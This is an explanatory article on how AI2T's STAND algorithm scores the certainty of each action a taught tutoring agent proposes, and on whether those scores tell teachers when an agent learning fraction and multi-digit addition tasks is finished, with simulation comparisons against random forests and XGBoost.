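# Per-action certainty scores for agents taught by people, and whether they show when teaching is finished

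## Teaching an agent and deciding when it is ready

A taught agent is a program that learns a task from one person's demonstrations and corrections rather than from a large dataset. The person solves a few problems for it, then sets it new ones and marks each action it proposes as correct or incorrect. Researchers call the wider field interactive task learning. Much of the work comes from education, where the aim is to build intelligent tutoring systems, which follow a student's solution step by step, check each step and supply the next one on request. *AI2T* (Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger, 2024) reports that programming such a tutor by hand can take 200 to 300 hours for every hour of instruction. It presents a system, also called AI2T, in which a person instead builds the tutor by teaching an agent for 20 to 30 minutes.

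To help teachers decide when to stop teaching, some agents attach a certainty score to each action they propose. In AI2T, the score runs from -100% (certain the action is wrong) to +100% (certain it is right). If the scores track the agent's actual accuracy, a teacher can continue while they are low and stop when they are high. Otherwise, the teacher may stop too early and give students a tutor that marks right answers wrong.

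### An agent that learns to add fractions

Fraction arithmetic is one of the two subjects people have taught AI2T. The finished tutor must handle multiplication and addition with either equal or unequal denominators. When adding fractions with unequal denominators, the student converts them first.

Suppose the teacher starts with 1/2 + 1/3. She ticks a box to show that the fractions need converting, types 6 as each new denominator and 3 and 2 as the new numerators, enters the answer 5/6 and presses "done". For every number she types, the agent searches for a formula that would produce it from the numbers on the screen. Sometimes several formulas may fit. The 6 could be 2 × 3 or 1 + 2 + 3, so the teacher clicks on the numbers she used to show which formula she meant.

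Each demonstration gives the agent a rule with three parts: how to compute the value, where on the screen to read and write, and when the action is appropriate (the precondition). For the conversion step, the precondition should be that the problem is an addition and the denominators differ.

The teacher now enters a second problem. The agent applies every rule whose conditions hold and lists the resulting actions, and she grades each one. If a correct action is missing from the list, she demonstrates it. The agent uses her grades as examples to revise its preconditions, and the cycle repeats. Weitekamp and colleagues describe a typical AI2T session of 10 to 20 problems, in which the teacher solves only two or three completely by hand. Solving those takes about five minutes, and grading takes the other 15 to 25.

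### Why preconditions are the slow part

The "how" and "where" parts usually settle after one or two examples. Preconditions take longer, as they did in earlier systems. Matsuda, Cohen and Koedinger (2014), in *Teaching the Teacher*, trained an agent called SimStudent to solve algebra equations, using an existing tutoring program in place of a human teacher. After 20 training problems, they read the faulty rules and traced every remaining error to a wrong precondition rather than to the part of the rule that computes the answer. For example, one subtraction rule applied to any equation with a polynomial on the left, so the agent would subtract a term from ax + bx = c when it should have combined ax and bx.

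The difficulty in the fraction case is that several rules fit the first demonstration. After seeing 1/2 + 1/3, the agent could learn to convert when the denominators differ, when both numerators are 1, or whenever there is a plus sign. A second demonstration on 2/5 + 1/4 rules out the numerator condition but not the plus-sign condition. Only a problem like 1/4 + 2/4, where the agent proposes a conversion and the teacher marks it incorrect, rules out the plus-sign condition.

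*STAND* (Weitekamp, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the algorithm that learns AI2T's preconditions, describes the same difficulty in general terms. The agent learns from few examples, and the screen has many features, most of them irrelevant, so some will match the right answer by accident. Negative examples also become rarer as the agent improves, because it makes fewer mistakes for its teacher to mark.

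Those negative examples seem to matter a lot. Matsuda and colleagues compared an agent that received grades with one that only watched demonstrations. They scored each on the share of its proposed actions that were right, counting zero for any step with no right action. The graded agent scored 0.80 and the other 0.62. Part of the gap arose because the graded agent accumulated about four times as many examples. But when the researchers made the demonstration-only agent learn from every demonstration, including those its rules already explained, its score rose only to 0.70.

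Corrected mistakes can also come back. When an agent refits its preconditions after each grade to fit the newest example, it may again permit an action that the teacher ruled out earlier. She will find out only if she returns to a similar problem.

### The stopping problem

The teacher has to judge how the agent will behave on problems she has not shown it, but she has seen its behavior only on problems she chose. In *Apprentice Tutor Builder* (Smith, Gupta and MacLellan, 2024), 14 people, all but one with some teaching experience, each taught an agent to multiply fractions and to add fractions with equal denominators, and decided for themselves when to stop. Thirteen of the agents solved all 20 randomly generated fraction problems in the test. The other solved 20% of the multiplication problems. Its teacher had used only multiplication problems with a 1 in at least one numerator, and the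 agent had learned to copy the other numerator into the answer. Copying and multiplying give the same numerator on problems like 1/3 × 2/5, so more practice on such problems would not have exposed the fault.

After the agent first solved a fraction problem completely, participants with little programming experience gave it an average of 0.33 more fraction problems, while those with more experience gave it 2.25. When asked whether the agent had fully learned the tasks, one participant replied, "Possibly. I think I'd have to do it a little more to know".

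In robotics, the teacher's own success can be similarly misleading. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026) reports simulations in which every demonstration completed the task, yet variation in the path, timing or angle of contact cut the trained robot's success rate by 70 percentage points on average.

The most direct evidence on when people stop teaching comes from an earlier agent that displayed no certainty scores. In *An Interaction Design for Machine Teaching to Develop AI Tutors*, Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger (2020) recruited ten master's and PhD students in educational technology to teach the agent three-digit addition, with the carrying written out. The students first worked through 11 set problems that covered all eight patterns of carrying, plus cases where a forgotten carry would change the pattern. They then chose their own problems until they thought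 the agent was finished or, in most cases, until 45 minutes had passed.

The researchers graded the agents on model-tracing completeness, which is the share of problem states in which the agent proposes every correct next action and no incorrect one. A tutor needs to meet this demanding standard because students may take the steps in any legitimate order and will also try wrong ones. The median completeness was 92%, and the median teaching time was 41 minutes. Three agents came within two points of 100%, but none reached it. When the researchers tested the system themselves, they could teach an agent to 100% in about 20 minutes, so the agent was capable of learning the task.

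Most participants believed their agent was complete before the 45 minutes were up, but all of them were wrong. They also said that it was hard to be certain when the agent was complete, and that they felt surer of their progress in the conventional authoring tool they tried for comparison, which showed the solution paths as a graph. They completed an average of 20% of the work with that tool.

Being correct in 92% of states is further from finished than it sounds. A three-digit addition takes about seven steps, so if the faulty states were scattered at random, a student would get through a whole problem without meeting one only 56% of the time (0.92 to the seventh power). Real faults cluster, so this is only a rough guide.

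The 92% may also somewhat overstate how well the agents learned. The agents were graded on the 11 problems used in teaching as well as 12 new ones, and a researcher sat with each participant and stepped in fairly often, for example to point out that an absent carry means a blank box and not a zero. The study, with ten people and one arithmetic task, is too small to show how common overconfidence is among teachers in general. But it is good evidence that these teachers needed some other indication of progress. Weitekamp and colleagues suggested having the agent estimate its confidence in each proposed action and put the actions it is least confident about at the top of the list.

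### Four questions about one number

A teacher who sees "90%" beside an action could take it as an answer to any of these questions:

- Is this action right?
- Do actions scored at 90% turn out right 90% of the time?
- Is the agent improving?
- Is the whole program finished?

A score can do well on one of them and badly on another. For simplicity, suppose that scores run from 0 to 100% and that a fraction agent proposes ten actions, nine of them correct. If it scores all ten at 90%, its calibration is perfect because the stated certainty matches the share of correct actions, but the teacher can't tell from the scores which action is wrong. If it instead scores the nine correct actions at 60% and the incorrect one at 40%, she can spot the mistake immediately, but the calibration is poor because the actions scored at 60% were all correct.

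Improvement, by contrast, concerns how scores change. Suppose a lesson raises the scores of five correct actions from 10% to 20%. All five scores moved in the right direction, so a teacher watching the trend would rightly conclude that the agent is learning. The AI2T researchers measure this property and call it productive monotonicity. But the scores are still far too low as probabilities, since all five actions scored at 20% were correct. Conversely, scores that slip from 99% to 96% on correct actions move in the wrong direction but remain close to the truth.

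Scores that are too low and scores that are too high are not equally harmful to a teacher. If 99% of the actions scored around 90% are correct, she may teach longer than necessary, but if only 70% are correct, she may stop too soon. This is a reason to look at precision at a given certainty, meaning the share of actions scored at that level that are correct. In the *STAND* paper, Weitekamp and colleagues check calibration by sorting predictions into 25 narrow bands of stated probability and computing the precision in each. They use precision because the teacher sees only the actions that the agent predicts to be correct.

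That restriction matters most when deciding whether the program is finished. An agent might face ten problem states partway through converting two fractions, where the student may fill in the boxes in any order. In each state the agent proposes one action, which is correct and has a score of 100%, but in four of the states there is a second correct action that none of its rules produces. Precision is 100% and calibration is perfect, but completeness is only 60%. Only actions that the agent proposes get scores, so the teacher has to notice the missing ones herself.

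In the 2020 addition study, 45% of the states in the new problems were on alternative paths. An agent that followed only one correct path through each problem could therefore have scored at most 55% for completeness, even if all its proposals were correct.

### Testing on unseen problems

The usual way to find out whether an agent is finished is to run it on problems kept out of training and count the errors, which is called a holdout test. In the AI2T user studies, Weitekamp and colleagues waited until a participant declared the agent complete and then graded it on 100 held-out problems. They could do this because they already had a correct tutor for each subject to grade against. A teacher building a new tutor has no such program and would have to check all 100 problems by hand.

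An agent that solves every test problem may still fail on new ones. If it fails on a share p of all problems, the chance that n random problems show no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a test that shows no failures, which is close to 3/n when p is small. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30, and credited it to the statistician James Hanley. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* works through the case of 100 patients without an adverse event, where the upper limit is 3%. Likewise, an agent that solves 100 random problems without a failure could still fail on about one new problem in 33.

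After a small test, the true error rate could be much higher than that. Each of the thirteen successful agents in the *Apprentice Tutor Builder* study got ten out of ten on multiplication. The approximation is too rough for a sample of ten, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26% on the error rate.

The bound applies to the underlying failure rate, but people sometimes misread it as a forecast of future failures. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) point out in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that three is not a proper upper limit for the number of events in a future sample. If the true failure rate were 3%, the next 100 problems would contain more than three failures about 35% of the time.

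The rule also assumes that the test problems are a random sample of those the agent will be given in use. Problems that a teacher makes up are not a random sample, as the multiplication problems with a 1 in the numerator show. She also can't count the problems that the agent got right during the lesson, because it kept learning after each one and a later revision may have brought back an old mistake. To get the limit down to 1%, she would need the agent to solve about 300 new random problems without an error, whereas the whole lesson took 10 to 20 problems.

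## How AI2T scores each proposed action from -100% to +100%

AI2T shows each action's score in two places. A window below the tutor lists the actions the agent proposes for the current step, with a score beside each one, and the teacher can mark them right or wrong there. A graph to the side shows the agent's solution. Each node is a state of the problem, and each edge is an action that leads to the next state. The edges have scores too, so the teacher can look further along the solution for steps the agent is unsure of.

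One screen in the AI2T paper shows the agent proposing three actions at the start of the problem 1/9 + 1/3. The first, with a score of 49%, would enter a 1 as a numerator because 1 × 1 = 1, which would be right for multiplying the fractions but is wrong for adding them. The third, with a score of 66%, is the correct next step. The correct action scores higher than this incorrect one, although neither score is high.

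The scores are less helpful on another screen, where the problem is 4/5 × 8/3. The teacher has just demonstrated two actions, and the agent proposes two others that are both wrong but have scores of 97%.

When every action the agent proposes in a state scores 100%, Weitekamp and colleagues consider this a "fairly strong indication" that it will propose all the correct actions and no incorrect ones in similar states. If any score is lower, they suggest that the teacher give the agent more problems, so even 97% is not enough.

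The teacher will rarely see a negative score on a new proposal, because the agent lists only the actions it predicts to be correct.

### How STAND learns a precondition

The scores come from the 2024 version of STAND, the algorithm that learns the agent's preconditions. The agent needs preconditions both for rules that produce a single step, such as multiplying two denominators, and for rules that choose a whole procedure, such as converting two fractions and then adding them.

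Some earlier agents learned their preconditions with decision trees. A decision tree sorts examples with yes-or-no questions about their features. At each point, the algorithm picks the question that best separates the correct examples from the incorrect ones. It stops when each group contains only one kind of example. These final groups are the tree's leaves.

However, several questions may separate a small set of examples equally well. In the following invented case, the agent has seen the conversion step on three problems and describes each with six features.

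| Problem | Is converting correct? | Plus sign | Denominators differ | First numerator is 1 | Second numerator is 1 | First denominator is 4 | Second denominator is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 + 1/3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2/5 + 1/4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1/4 + 2/4 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Three questions separate these examples perfectly: whether the denominators differ, whether the second numerator is 1, and whether the first denominator is 4. Only the first is relevant to when to convert. A decision tree breaks the tie at random, so it has a two-in-three chance of picking an irrelevant question.

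Gini impurity, a common measure of the separation, is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each kind of example in a group. The three examples together have an impurity of 1 − (4/9 + 1/9) = 4/9. Each of the three tied questions reduces the average impurity to 0, while asking whether the first numerator is 1 reduces it only to 1/3.

STAND keeps all three tied questions instead of picking one. It also keeps questions nearly as good as the best, which in the 2026 version means those whose reduction in impurity is within about 10% of the largest.

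Keeping so many questions could make the tree enormous, because every new group may have ties of its own. STAND avoids this by joining branches that select the same examples. These branches can share a node because the next questions depend only on which examples are in the group. In the fraction case, the three questions have six possible answers but lead to only two nodes, one with the two correct examples and one with the incorrect example. Branches usually overlap less than this. Weitekamp and colleagues show a case with seven training examples in which six branches lead to four nodes. They report that STAND often takes only slightly longer to train than a single decision tree.

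Each leaf also records every feature its examples have in common, called its bounding conditions. The two correct conversion examples share four: a plus sign, different denominators, a second numerator of 1, and a first denominator other than 4. The other leaf contains only one example, so all six of that example's features are bounding conditions.

A leaf therefore has a loose description, which is the questions that lead to it, and a strict one, which is the full list of bounding conditions. The correct precondition for the conversion step, "there is a plus sign and the denominators differ," is stricter than any one of the tied questions but looser than all four bounding conditions together.

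This design borrows from version-space learning, which tracks all the rules that agree with every example so far. In the classic method, one wrongly graded example can leave no rule that fits, and the learner cannot represent preconditions that contain an "or". STAND only approximates a version space, but it avoids both problems.

### Calculating the score

The 2024 *STAND* paper calls the score instance certainty. To score a new action, STAND follows every branch whose condition the action meets and finds all the leaves that it reaches. For each of those leaves, STAND calculates how many of the bounding conditions the action satisfies:

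match = conditions satisfied ÷ total conditions in the leaf

STAND averages the matches over the positive leaves, which contain correct examples, and separately over the negative leaves, which contain incorrect ones. The score is the larger average, with a minus sign if it comes from the negative leaves. If P is the positive average and N is the negative average, then:

instance certainty = P if P is larger, or −N if N is larger

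The formula printed in the 2024 paper omits the minus sign. Without it, no score could be negative, but the paper gives the range as -100% to 100%.

Suppose the agent from the fraction example considers converting the fractions in 1/2 × 1/3, which would be wrong. The denominators differ, the second numerator is 1 and the first denominator is not 4, so the answers to all three questions lead to the positive leaf. The action satisfies three of the four bounding conditions, failing only the one that requires a plus sign, and reaches no negative leaf, so its score is +75%.

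Converting would be correct for 1/4 + 2/3. The question about different denominators leads to the positive leaf, where the action satisfies two of four conditions (50%). The other two questions lead to the negative leaf, where it satisfies four of six (67%). The score is -67%, so the agent does not propose converting, and the teacher has to demonstrate it.

A larger model can have several leaves on each side. Suppose that another action reaches two positive leaves and one negative leaf:

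- In one positive leaf, it satisfies 3 of 6 conditions (50%).
- In the other positive leaf, it satisfies 5 of 5 (100%).
- In the negative leaf, it satisfies 2 of 5 (40%).

The positive average is 75% and the negative average is 40%, so the teacher sees +75%.

Every condition within a leaf counts equally, whether or not it matters to the task. The missing plus sign in 1/2 × 1/3 lowered the score by 25 points only because the leaf had four conditions. If the leaf had 33 conditions and the action satisfied the other 32, the score would be 97%. The same may have happened on the 4/5 × 8/3 screen. If the agent had learned mainly from addition problems, a multiplication problem could satisfy nearly all of the agent's conditions and still fail the one that mattered.

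Correct actions can score low early in a lesson because the examples in a leaf are likely to share some irrelevant features by accident. A new problem loses points for each of these features it lacks.

### How a grade changes later scores

Suppose the teacher marks the action with three leaves as correct. In the first positive leaf, the action lacked three of the six features that the earlier examples shared, so STAND drops those three conditions and keeps the other three. The second positive leaf does not change, because the action already satisfied all five of that leaf's conditions.

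The negative leaf now contains a correct example along with its incorrect ones, so STAND adds questions to separate them. If the questions higher in the tree stay the same, the action will reach only positive leaves and satisfy all their conditions, and its score will rise from +75% to +100%.

The teacher already knew that this action was correct, so changes to the scores of other actions are more useful. In the fraction example, she demonstrates the conversion that the agent failed to propose for 1/4 + 2/3. That problem has a second numerator of 2 and a first denominator of 4, so the two irrelevant questions no longer separate the examples perfectly. STAND drops them and keeps only the question about different denominators, which still does.

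The positive leaf now contains three examples, which share only a plus sign and different denominators. Converting will therefore score +100% on any addition problem with different denominators. The score for the mistaken conversion in 1/2 × 1/3 falls from +75% to +50%, because it meets only one of the two remaining conditions, different denominators.

Because +50% is positive, the agent will still propose the conversion. Once the teacher marks it incorrect, STAND has to separate it from the correct examples, which it can only do by checking for the plus sign. The agent has then learned the full precondition from five examples.

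A low score can therefore show the teacher where another example would help. Weitekamp and colleagues explain in the AI2T paper that grading a low-scoring action tends to improve the agent considerably, because the grade rules out many of the bad preconditions that still fit the earlier examples. Marking an action correct when it already scores +100% usually helps less, because the action already satisfies all the conditions in its positive leaves, leaving STAND none to drop there.

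### What a single signed score leaves out

The teacher would at first see +75% for both the mistaken conversion in 1/2 × 1/3 and the action with three leaves. The conversion's score involved no negative leaf, but the other action had a 40% match on the negative side, meaning that some of STAND's remaining candidate preconditions would have ruled it out.

The score can also change abruptly when the positive and negative averages are close. If the positive average is 51% and the negative average is 50%, the score is +51%. If the negative average then rises to 52%, the score drops 103 points to -52%, and the agent stops proposing the action.

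MYCIN, a medical program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, also used a signed scale but handled conflicting evidence differently. It used rules from physicians to identify the causes of infections and gave each conclusion a certainty factor between -1 and +1. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, explains that they originally calculated this factor by subtracting a measure of disbelief from a measure of belief.

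Simple subtraction gave too much weight to a single piece of contrary evidence. In the developers' example, eight or nine rules bring the measure of belief in a conclusion to 0.999. One opposing rule with a strength of 0.8 then reduces the certainty factor to 0.199, just below MYCIN's threshold of 0.2 for acting on a conclusion. From about 1977, the developers divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two measures, which gives about 0.99 in the same example.

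The following table applies the three methods to the same pairs of numbers, with MYCIN's certainty factors written as percentages.

| For the action | Against the action | 2024 STAND | Original MYCIN | Revised MYCIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0% | +75% | +75% | +75% |
| 75% | 40% | +75% | +35% | +58% |
| 75% | 74% | +75% | +1% | +4% |

Both versions of MYCIN's formula give a lower number when there is evidence against a conclusion, whereas the 2024 version of STAND gives +75% in every row. The 2026 version of STAND uses a different formula, which lowers the score when the leaves disagree. In MYCIN, however, a certainty factor of 0 can mean either that there is no information or that the evidence for and against a conclusion cancels out, according to notes from the University of Texas at Austin.

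The two scales also measure different things. Heckerman (2013) emphasizes in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* that a certainty factor describes a change in belief, not how likely a conclusion is. In MYCIN's original definition, a factor of +0.5 means that the evidence closes half the gap between the current probability and certainty. It would raise a probability of 10% to 55%, or one of 50% to 75%.

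Instance certainty measures how closely an action resembles earlier examples, so a score of +75% does not mean that the action has a 75% chance of being correct. The two numbers might be close in practice, but the formula does not guarantee it.

### When a score of 100% is wrong

A score of +100% means the action satisfies every bounding condition in all the positive leaves it reaches, so it has every feature that the correct examples in each of those leaves share. It may also reach a negative leaf, because a weaker match there would not change the score.

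A wrong action cannot score +100% if the precondition is a list of features joined by "and", the agent can detect those features, and the teacher has made no grading mistakes. For example, the conversion step requires a plus sign and different denominators. Every correct example has both features, so both will be bounding conditions in every positive leaf. A wrong action lacks at least one of them and must score below +100%.

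It does not hold for preconditions that contain an "or". Weitekamp and colleagues warn that a score of 100% can be wrong if the training examples are too alike or if few of them are negative.

Suppose one rule multiplies the two denominators. It should apply if the problem is a multiplication or if the denominators differ. The agent has been given two correct examples, 2/5 × 1/5 and 1/2 + 1/3. With no incorrect examples to separate them from, STAND puts both in one leaf.

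The two examples match on three of the six features used before: the second numerator is 1, the first denominator is not 4, and the second denominator is not 4. They have different operations, and only one has different denominators, so neither part of the true precondition is a bounding condition. If the agent considers multiplying the denominators in 3/7 + 1/7, the action satisfies all three conditions and scores +100%, but it is wrong because this is an addition problem with equal denominators.

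One negative example may not be enough to fix this. If the teacher marks the same action incorrect on 1/4 + 2/4, STAND can separate that problem from the two correct ones by its second numerator or either of its denominators. It can do this without testing the operation or whether the denominators differ, so the score on 3/7 + 1/7 stays at +100%. This happens because the correct examples were so alike that irrelevant features could explain the teacher's grade.

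A negative example that more closely resembled the correct ones would work better. If the teacher marked the action incorrect on 3/7 + 1/7, STAND would have to put the two correct examples in separate leaves. But she would need to try a problem of this kind first, and she has little reason to when the screen is full of 100% scores.

### From single actions to whole problems

Weitekamp and colleagues score a whole problem by taking the lowest score among its actions. If nine actions score 100% and one scores 60%, the problem scores 60%. MYCIN similarly took the lowest certainty among a rule's conditions when the rule required several to hold at once.

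The minimum score is useful for finding problems that contain a weak step, but it is not the probability that the agent will solve the whole problem, even if the individual scores are accurate probabilities. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right. The minimum is 95%, but if the errors are independent, the agent will get all ten steps right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). For a 95% chance of solving the whole problem, it would need about a 99.5% chance of getting each step right.

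But errors tend to cluster. For example, an agent that wrongly decides to convert two fractions may get all four conversion steps wrong. The agent would solve the ten-step problem 95% of the time if all its errors occurred together, but only 50% of the time if no two occurred in the same attempt. The minimum is therefore the most optimistic estimate possible.

The minimum score across a problem's steps can be the same for problems with very different chances of success. It is 95% for a problem with one step at 95% and nine at 100%, and also for a problem with all ten steps at 95%. The agent would solve the first problem 95% of the time but, if errors are independent, the second only about 60% of the time.

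Multiplying AI2T's displayed scores would not solve this, because the scores are not probabilities. Ten correct actions scored at 66% each would give a product of less than 2%, even though the agent had solved the problem perfectly.

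## The 2024 simulations: certainty scores against random forests and XGBoost

Existing algorithms give probabilities with their predictions, so a new score is useful only if it gives the teacher better information. Weitekamp and colleagues tested this by simulating lessons in which STAND, a random forest or XGBoost learned the agent's preconditions. Random forests and XGBoost both combine many decision trees, but they calculate probabilities differently.

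### How the rivals produce a probability

A random forest trains each tree separately on its own random sample of the examples. The sample is as large as the original set, but the algorithm draws with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others are missing. The simulations used the forest from scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library. According to scikit-learn's *RandomForestClassifier* page, each tree's probability for a label is the share of examples in the leaf that have that label, and the forest averages these probabilities over all its trees.

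Weitekamp and colleagues used random forests of 100 trees and set no limit on tree size, so each tree could grow until every leaf held only one kind of example. Such a tree gives an action either a 0% or a 100% probability of being correct, so the forest's probability is the percentage of trees that predict "correct".

The random samples can leave out an important example. The agent in the previous section had three examples of the conversion step, two correct and one incorrect. A random sample of three misses the incorrect one about 30% of the time (2/3 cubed), and a tree trained on that sample will predict that converting is right for every problem. Having more examples does not solve this, because even with 100 examples, each one is missing from about 37% of the samples.

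XGBoost trains its trees one after another, and each new tree tries to correct the errors that remain. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* explains that every leaf holds a number and that the model adds up the numbers from the leaves an action reaches. A logistic function turns the sum s into a probability:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of 0 gives 50%, 2.2 gives 90% and 4.6 gives 99%. No finite sum gives exactly 100%, so an XGBoost score of 100% is always rounded.

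Chen and Guestrin's paper *XGBoost* (2016) describes a penalty that favors simple models. Part of the penalty reduces the numbers in the leaves, especially in leaves with few examples. For yes-or-no predictions, the number in a leaf is:

leaf value = sum of errors ÷ (sum of p(1 − p) + λ)

Here p is the current probability for each example in the leaf, the error is the true label (1 or 0) minus p, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose every example starts at 50% and λ is 1. A leaf with three correct examples gets a value of 1.5 ÷ 1.75 = 0.86, which corresponds to a probability of 70%. A leaf with 30 correct examples gets 15 ÷ 8.5 = 1.76, which corresponds to 85%. In practice XGBoost takes smaller steps and needs several trees to get this far.

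The three algorithms compute certainty differently, so they can give the same action different scores. A random forest's score depends on how many trees agree, XGBoost's depends partly on how many examples support the prediction, and STAND's instance certainty depends on how closely the action resembles earlier examples.

To compare random forests and XGBoost with STAND, Weitekamp and colleagues put their predicted labels' probabilities on STAND's signed scale, making the probability negative when the label was "incorrect". If 80 of a forest's 100 trees predict that an action is incorrect, the action's score is -80%. The predicted label always has a probability of at least 50%, so these scores never fall between -50% and +50%, although STAND's sometimes do. The conversion does not affect whether a score goes up or down, because a higher probability of being correct still gives a higher signed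 score.

### An ideal teacher and 100 problems

The simulated teacher graded every action the agent proposed and never made a mistake. When a correct action was missing, the teacher demonstrated it and supplied the formula and the numbers it used. It also covered every legitimate order of steps. The agent therefore learned almost immediately how to compute each value and where to write it. Nearly all its remaining errors came from faulty preconditions, for which it received only the grades as feedback.

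The two subjects were fraction arithmetic and three-digit addition with carrying. For each algorithm, Weitekamp and colleagues ran the training 40 times, each on 100 randomly generated problems. After every training problem, they tested the agent on 100 holdout problems. They also tested a single decision tree, which used STAND's code but kept only one randomly chosen question wherever several were tied.

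These agents lacked process-learning, a component AI2T gained later that organizes steps into procedures and learns their order from the teacher's demonstrations. Without it, the agent has to learn the order through preconditions. This is difficult in multi-column addition because some preconditions are joined by "or". Before starting a new column, the agent must check that it has written the carry from the last column or that there was nothing to carry. Fraction arithmetic mostly needs preconditions joined by "and", which are easier for STAND to learn.

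The AI2T paper reports the average model-tracing completeness of each kind of agent and how many agents reached 100%. It also includes a version of STAND with process-learning.

| Algorithm | Addition, after 20 problems | Addition, after 100 | Complete agents | Fractions, after 20 problems | Fractions, after 100 | Complete agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAND with process-learning | 99.72% | 100% | 40 of 40 | 99.69% | 99.99% | 38 of 40 |
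| STAND | 85.45% | 98.62% | 19 of 40 | 98.72% | 99.99% | 38 of 40 |
| Decision tree | 75.75% | 96.97% | 10 of 40 | 88.15% | 99.88% | 38 of 40 |
| Random forest | 64.16% | 95.53% | 0 of 40 | 88.13% | 98.97% | 11 of 40 |
| XGBoost | 81.20% | 98.01% | 3 of 40 | 81.12% | 97.34% | 27 of 40 |

STAND learned faster than the other methods in both subjects. Its lead was largest early on, when it matters most, because people teach AI2T with far fewer than 100 problems. By the end of the addition lessons, STAND's average was only 0.6 points above XGBoost's, but 19 of its agents were complete, compared with three of XGBoost's. So a small difference in average completeness can matter a lot to a teacher who wants a tutor without faults.

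Weitekamp and colleagues think the forest did poorly on addition problems because its random samples left out important edge cases. If only one of 100 examples shows that an action is wrong when there is nothing to carry, about 37 of the 100 trees would be trained without that example.

The simulations also measured how often corrected mistakes came back. Weitekamp and colleagues found that STAND did no better than a single decision tree overall, though it did slightly better on fractions. It generally had fewer recurring errors than the random forest or XGBoost. A teacher would seldom see a correct proposal disappear, because relatively few of STAND's recurring errors were of that kind.

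### Did the scores move in the right direction?

Productive monotonicity is the share of score changes on holdout actions that move toward the true label, which is +100% for a correct action and -100% for an incorrect one. If scores moved at random, productive monotonicity would be about 50%.

| Algorithm | Addition | Fractions |
|---|---|---|
| STAND | 56.74% | 78.54% |
| Random forest | 51.26% | 50.61% |
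| XGBoost | 52.58% | 50.90% |

STAND made nearly four productive changes for every unproductive one on fraction problems, while random forests and XGBoost made about as many productive changes as unproductive ones. The difference was much smaller on addition problems, where STAND made about 1.3 productive changes for every unproductive one.

For addition, the share of STAND's score changes that were productive was below 50% for the first 60 problems and above 50% afterwards. If the changes were spread evenly over the lesson, at least two-thirds of those after problem 60 must have been productive to bring the total to 57%. But a real teacher would usually have stopped long before problem 60. In an addition lesson of 10 to 20 problems with this version of the agent, a score change would have been slightly more likely to mislead her than to inform her.

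Weitekamp and colleagues suggest that the scores fell early on because STAND was still learning that the preconditions contained an "or". Suppose a correct action satisfies all the conditions of the only positive leaf, so it scores +100%. STAND then adds a second positive leaf after a later example, and the action satisfies only half of that leaf's conditions. The average falls to +75%, even though the new leaf lets the agent handle a case it previously got wrong. The preconditions for fractions seldom need an "or", so this was less likely to lower their scores.

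Process-learning might remove much of this problem, since it greatly simplifies the preconditions in the addition task, but the productive monotonicity figures come from agents without it.

### What productive monotonicity can miss

Productive monotonicity counts changes without regard to their size. If the scores of nine correct actions fall from 99% to 98% while the score of a tenth correct action rises from 50% to 95%, the agent has clearly improved, but only one of the ten changes counts as productive.

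This helps to explain how the forest's figure could be near 50% while its agents learned enough to raise their average completeness from 64% after 20 problems to 96% after 100. Many predictions must have changed from wrong to right, and each of those changes moved a score toward the true label. Smaller changes in the wrong direction could have offset them in the count.

We should expect those smaller changes from a random forest. By default, scikit-learn builds a new forest each time it trains, with new random samples. Suppose each tree has a 90% chance of predicting that a correct action is correct. A forest of 100 trees will score that action at 90% on average, but the score will typically be off by about 3 points in either direction. The scores from two successive forests will typically differ by about 4 points, even if the agent learned nothing in between. Half of those changes will go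 up and half will go down, which gives a productive monotonicity of 50%.

Now suppose the forest is learning, and each problem raises the underlying score by half a point. The random variation is much larger than this gain, so only about 55% of the changes will be productive. With 10,000 trees instead of 100, the variation would be a tenth as large and about 88% of the changes would be productive, even though the forest would be learning at the same rate.

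XGBoost differs in that, by default, it trains every tree on all the examples. But it also rebuilds its trees after each new example, and each tree depends on the errors of earlier trees. One new example can therefore slightly shift the scores of many unrelated actions. When most of those scores are already accurate, the shifts may be in either direction.

STAND does not have to choose at random between tied questions, and an action's score changes only when the leaves it reaches change. Some of STAND's advantage may come from this steadiness rather than from a better estimate of what it has learned. A comparison with larger forests, or one that weighted each change by its size, would help separate these two effects.

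A steady score still helps a teacher judge whether the latest change reflects learning. The simulations support the claim that changes in STAND's score are more informative about learning than changes in the random forest and XGBoost scores. The evidence is strong for fractions but weak for addition, where STAND's advantage appeared only late in the lesson.

The researchers tracked certainty scores for the same holdout actions throughout the lesson, but a teacher usually moves on to a new problem and sees scores for different actions. If those scores are higher than before, the agent may have improved, or the new problem may just be easier.

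A fixed rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves productive monotonicity unchanged, apart from rounding, but it can greatly improve calibration. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* guide describes one such rescaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to a model's scores and the true labels. The guide recommends fitting the curve on examples the model did not train on. A teacher with 10 to 20 problems has few to spare, so she could not easily correct badly calibrated scores herself.

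### Were the high scores right?

For a teacher deciding whether to stop teaching, the accuracy of high scores matters more than the direction in which scores change. Weitekamp and colleagues measured the precision of actions scored at 90% or above and, separately, of actions scored at exactly 100%.

| Actions scored at | STAND | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or above, addition | 93.19% | 97.15% | 98.35% |
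| 90% or above, fractions | 95.70% | 95.19% | 99.39% |
| Exactly 100%, addition | 99.81% | 94.79% | 100% |
| Exactly 100%, fractions | 100% | 93.72% | 100% |

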